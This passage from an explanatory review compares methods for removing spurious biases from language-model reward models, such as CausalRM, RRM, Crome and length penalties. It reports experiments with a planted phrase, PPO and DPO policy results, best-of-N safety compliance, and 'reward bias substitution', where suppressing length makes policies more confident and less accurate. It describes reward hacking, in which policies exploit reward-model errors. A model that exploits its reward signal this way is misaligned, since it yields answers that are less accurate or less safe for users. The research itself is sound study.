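Despite this, the method was more accurate than the other methods tested. On mathematics, it picked the better answer in 70.1% of comparisons like those in training and 85.6% of comparisons from other benchmarks, while the best other methods reached 68.3% and 83.0%. On dialogue, it led by 1.2 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively.

To test for length bias, Yang and colleagues grouped the preferred solutions to mathematics problems by length and computed each group's average score. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the penalty of Wang and colleagues, and 0.12 for ODIN, which learns separate rewards for quality and length and then discards the length reward. The penalty and ODIN were both given length as the bias to remove. Without its adversary, CausalRM's standard deviation rose to 0.13.

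The result is encouraging, but the test does not measure whether changing a solution's length would change its score. It compares solutions to different problems, and harder problems tend to need longer solutions. Bradley-Terry training uses only differences between answers to the same problem, so a reward model can give all answers to a hard problem lower scores without changing how they rank against each other. The averages could also be flat because the model favors longer solutions on some problems and shorter ones on others. The test uses only preferred solutions, so it doesn't show whether a long wrong solution can score higher than a short correct one. Adding padding to individual solutions would test the effect of length directly.

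Yang and colleagues directly tested whether reward models respond to a relevant feature, the correctness of the final answer. When they changed only the final answer of a correct solution to a wrong one, CausalRM lowered the solution's score in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for an ordinary reward model. When they corrected a wrong final answer instead, CausalRM raised the score in 86.6% of cases, compared with 63.7% for the ordinary model.

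In their most informative test of an irrelevant feature, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred dialogue answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one 94% of the time. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. Compared with training on clean data, the ordinary model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points to 59.2%, while CausalRM's fell by 1.7 points to 70.6%. Wang and colleagues' penalty method, with the phrase specified as a known artefact, reached 67.1% accuracy.

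The phrase predicts the labels very well, so one would expect a worse result from these losses. The bottleneck on the kept part cannot explain the difference, since removing that term lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points, while removing the adversary lowered it by 3.3. The adversary may help because Yang and colleagues train the whole language model, so its reversed gradient also changes $h$, which both parts share. That gradient may erase cues that are easy to detect, such as a fixed opening phrase, before the split. If so, it could also erase a relevant feature that is easy to detect.

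A harder version of the test would put the phrase in every preferred answer and no rejected one. As with the perfectly correlated cubes, a method without outside information could then only by luck avoid relying on the phrase.

### From benchmark accuracy to better chatbots

Greater accuracy in a reward model is useful only if it leads to better answers, and accuracy is a poor predictor of that. Yang and colleagues trained policies on each of their mathematics reward models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They measured how often the policies' final answers were correct, so the true reward was known. GoalRM learns a representation of the goal by contrasting good and bad answers. InfoRM uses an information bottleneck without splitting the representation.

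| Reward model | Reward model accuracy, familiar problems | Policy accuracy, familiar problems | Reward model accuracy, other benchmarks | Policy accuracy, other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 66.9% | – | 80.0% |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 85.6% | 89.6% |

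InfoRM's reward model scored less than two points below the ordinary one, but its policy scored about 20 points lower on familiar problems than the ordinary model's policy. InfoRM's policy increasingly wrote incomplete solutions that lacked a final answer in the required format. On other benchmarks, GoalRM was less accurate than the ordinary model but produced a much better policy. CausalRM led on all four measures, though its policy was only 1.5 and 1.1 points ahead of GoalRM's.

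For dialogue, a language model judged the policies' answers. On prompts like those in training, the CausalRM policy won 54.8% of comparisons with the policy trained on the ordinary reward model and lost 12.1%. Two other judge models also preferred it. These win rates are weaker evidence than the mathematics results because judges, like reward models, can favour length and style, and the comparison does not adjust for length.

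A policy test of RRM does adjust for length. Liu and colleagues used reward models to label pairs of answers, then trained policies on the labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The RRM policy's length-adjusted win rate was 52.49%, against 33.46% with an ordinary reward model. This gain of 19 points is much larger than RRM's 3.5-point gain in accuracy. But DPO learns from a set of labelled pairs, so it gives the policy less opportunity to exploit a reward model's errors than reinforcement learning, which keeps generating and scoring new answers. PRISM's policy tests also used DPO, along with best-of-eight sampling. Its policies had higher win rates than those from an ordinary reward model, RRM or ODIN, and their answers were of moderate length.

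Crome's evidence comes only from best-of-N sampling. GPT-4 compared the answers that Crome and an ordinary reward model picked. With four answers to choose from, Crome won 28% of comparisons and lost 14%. With 32, it won 45% and lost 22%. The paper presents this as an advantage that holds as N grows. In both cases, Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties. The gap between wins and losses was wider with 32 answers because the two models picked clearly different ones more often.

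Selection can expose a reward model's errors. In one safety test, the researchers gave the language model harmful requests and counted how often the selected answer complied.

| Answers to choose from | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

Crome did best at every number of candidate answers, but with all three reward models, the selected answers became less safe as that number grew. Crome slowed this decline but didn't stop it, despite its large gain in safety accuracy on RewardBench. Reinforcement learning would optimize against the reward model more strongly than choosing among 32 answers does, so the result doesn't show that a policy trained on Crome would be safe.

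### When removing one bias strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues tested the effect of suppressing a single irrelevant feature, answer length, during training. They trained the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on an existing reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer, and ran each version four times. The penalty shortened the answers as intended. It also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The penalty caused these changes, since confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels without it.

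A small calculation shows how this can happen even if the reward model gives no extra reward for confidence. Suppose that careful answers tend to be longer because caveats add words, and that a chatbot starts with the following mixture.

| Type of answer | Share before training | Share after penalising long answers by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Long and careful | 40% | 22% |
| Long and confident | 10% | 5% |
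| Short and careful | 10% | 15% |
| Short and confident | 40% | 58% |

The last column uses the formula for the best policy from the earlier drawer example, with $\beta = 1$ and no other differences in reward. The share of long answers falls from 50% to 27%, but the share of confident answers rises from 50% to 64%. If careful answers are more often correct, accuracy also falls.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, and they prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can rule it out. The score can be the same whether a correction succeeds, shifts the bias to another feature or lowers the true reward, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in the set. This is because two reward models can agree on all those answers and still lead policies to different new ones. Similarly, subtracting the right multiple of length from a reward can make its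 correlation with length zero on the test answers, but the same calculation on a trained policy's answers generally gives a different result. PRISM's near-zero correlations, for instance, were measured on RM-Bench's answers, so they may not hold for a trained policy's answers.

They examined 30 published methods for correcting such biases and found that none came with the evidence needed to show that it worked. To test a method, they recommend starting from at least two different policies, applying best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, and measuring the correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy of the new answers. Measuring several features matters because the penalty in their experiment would have passed a test of length alone.
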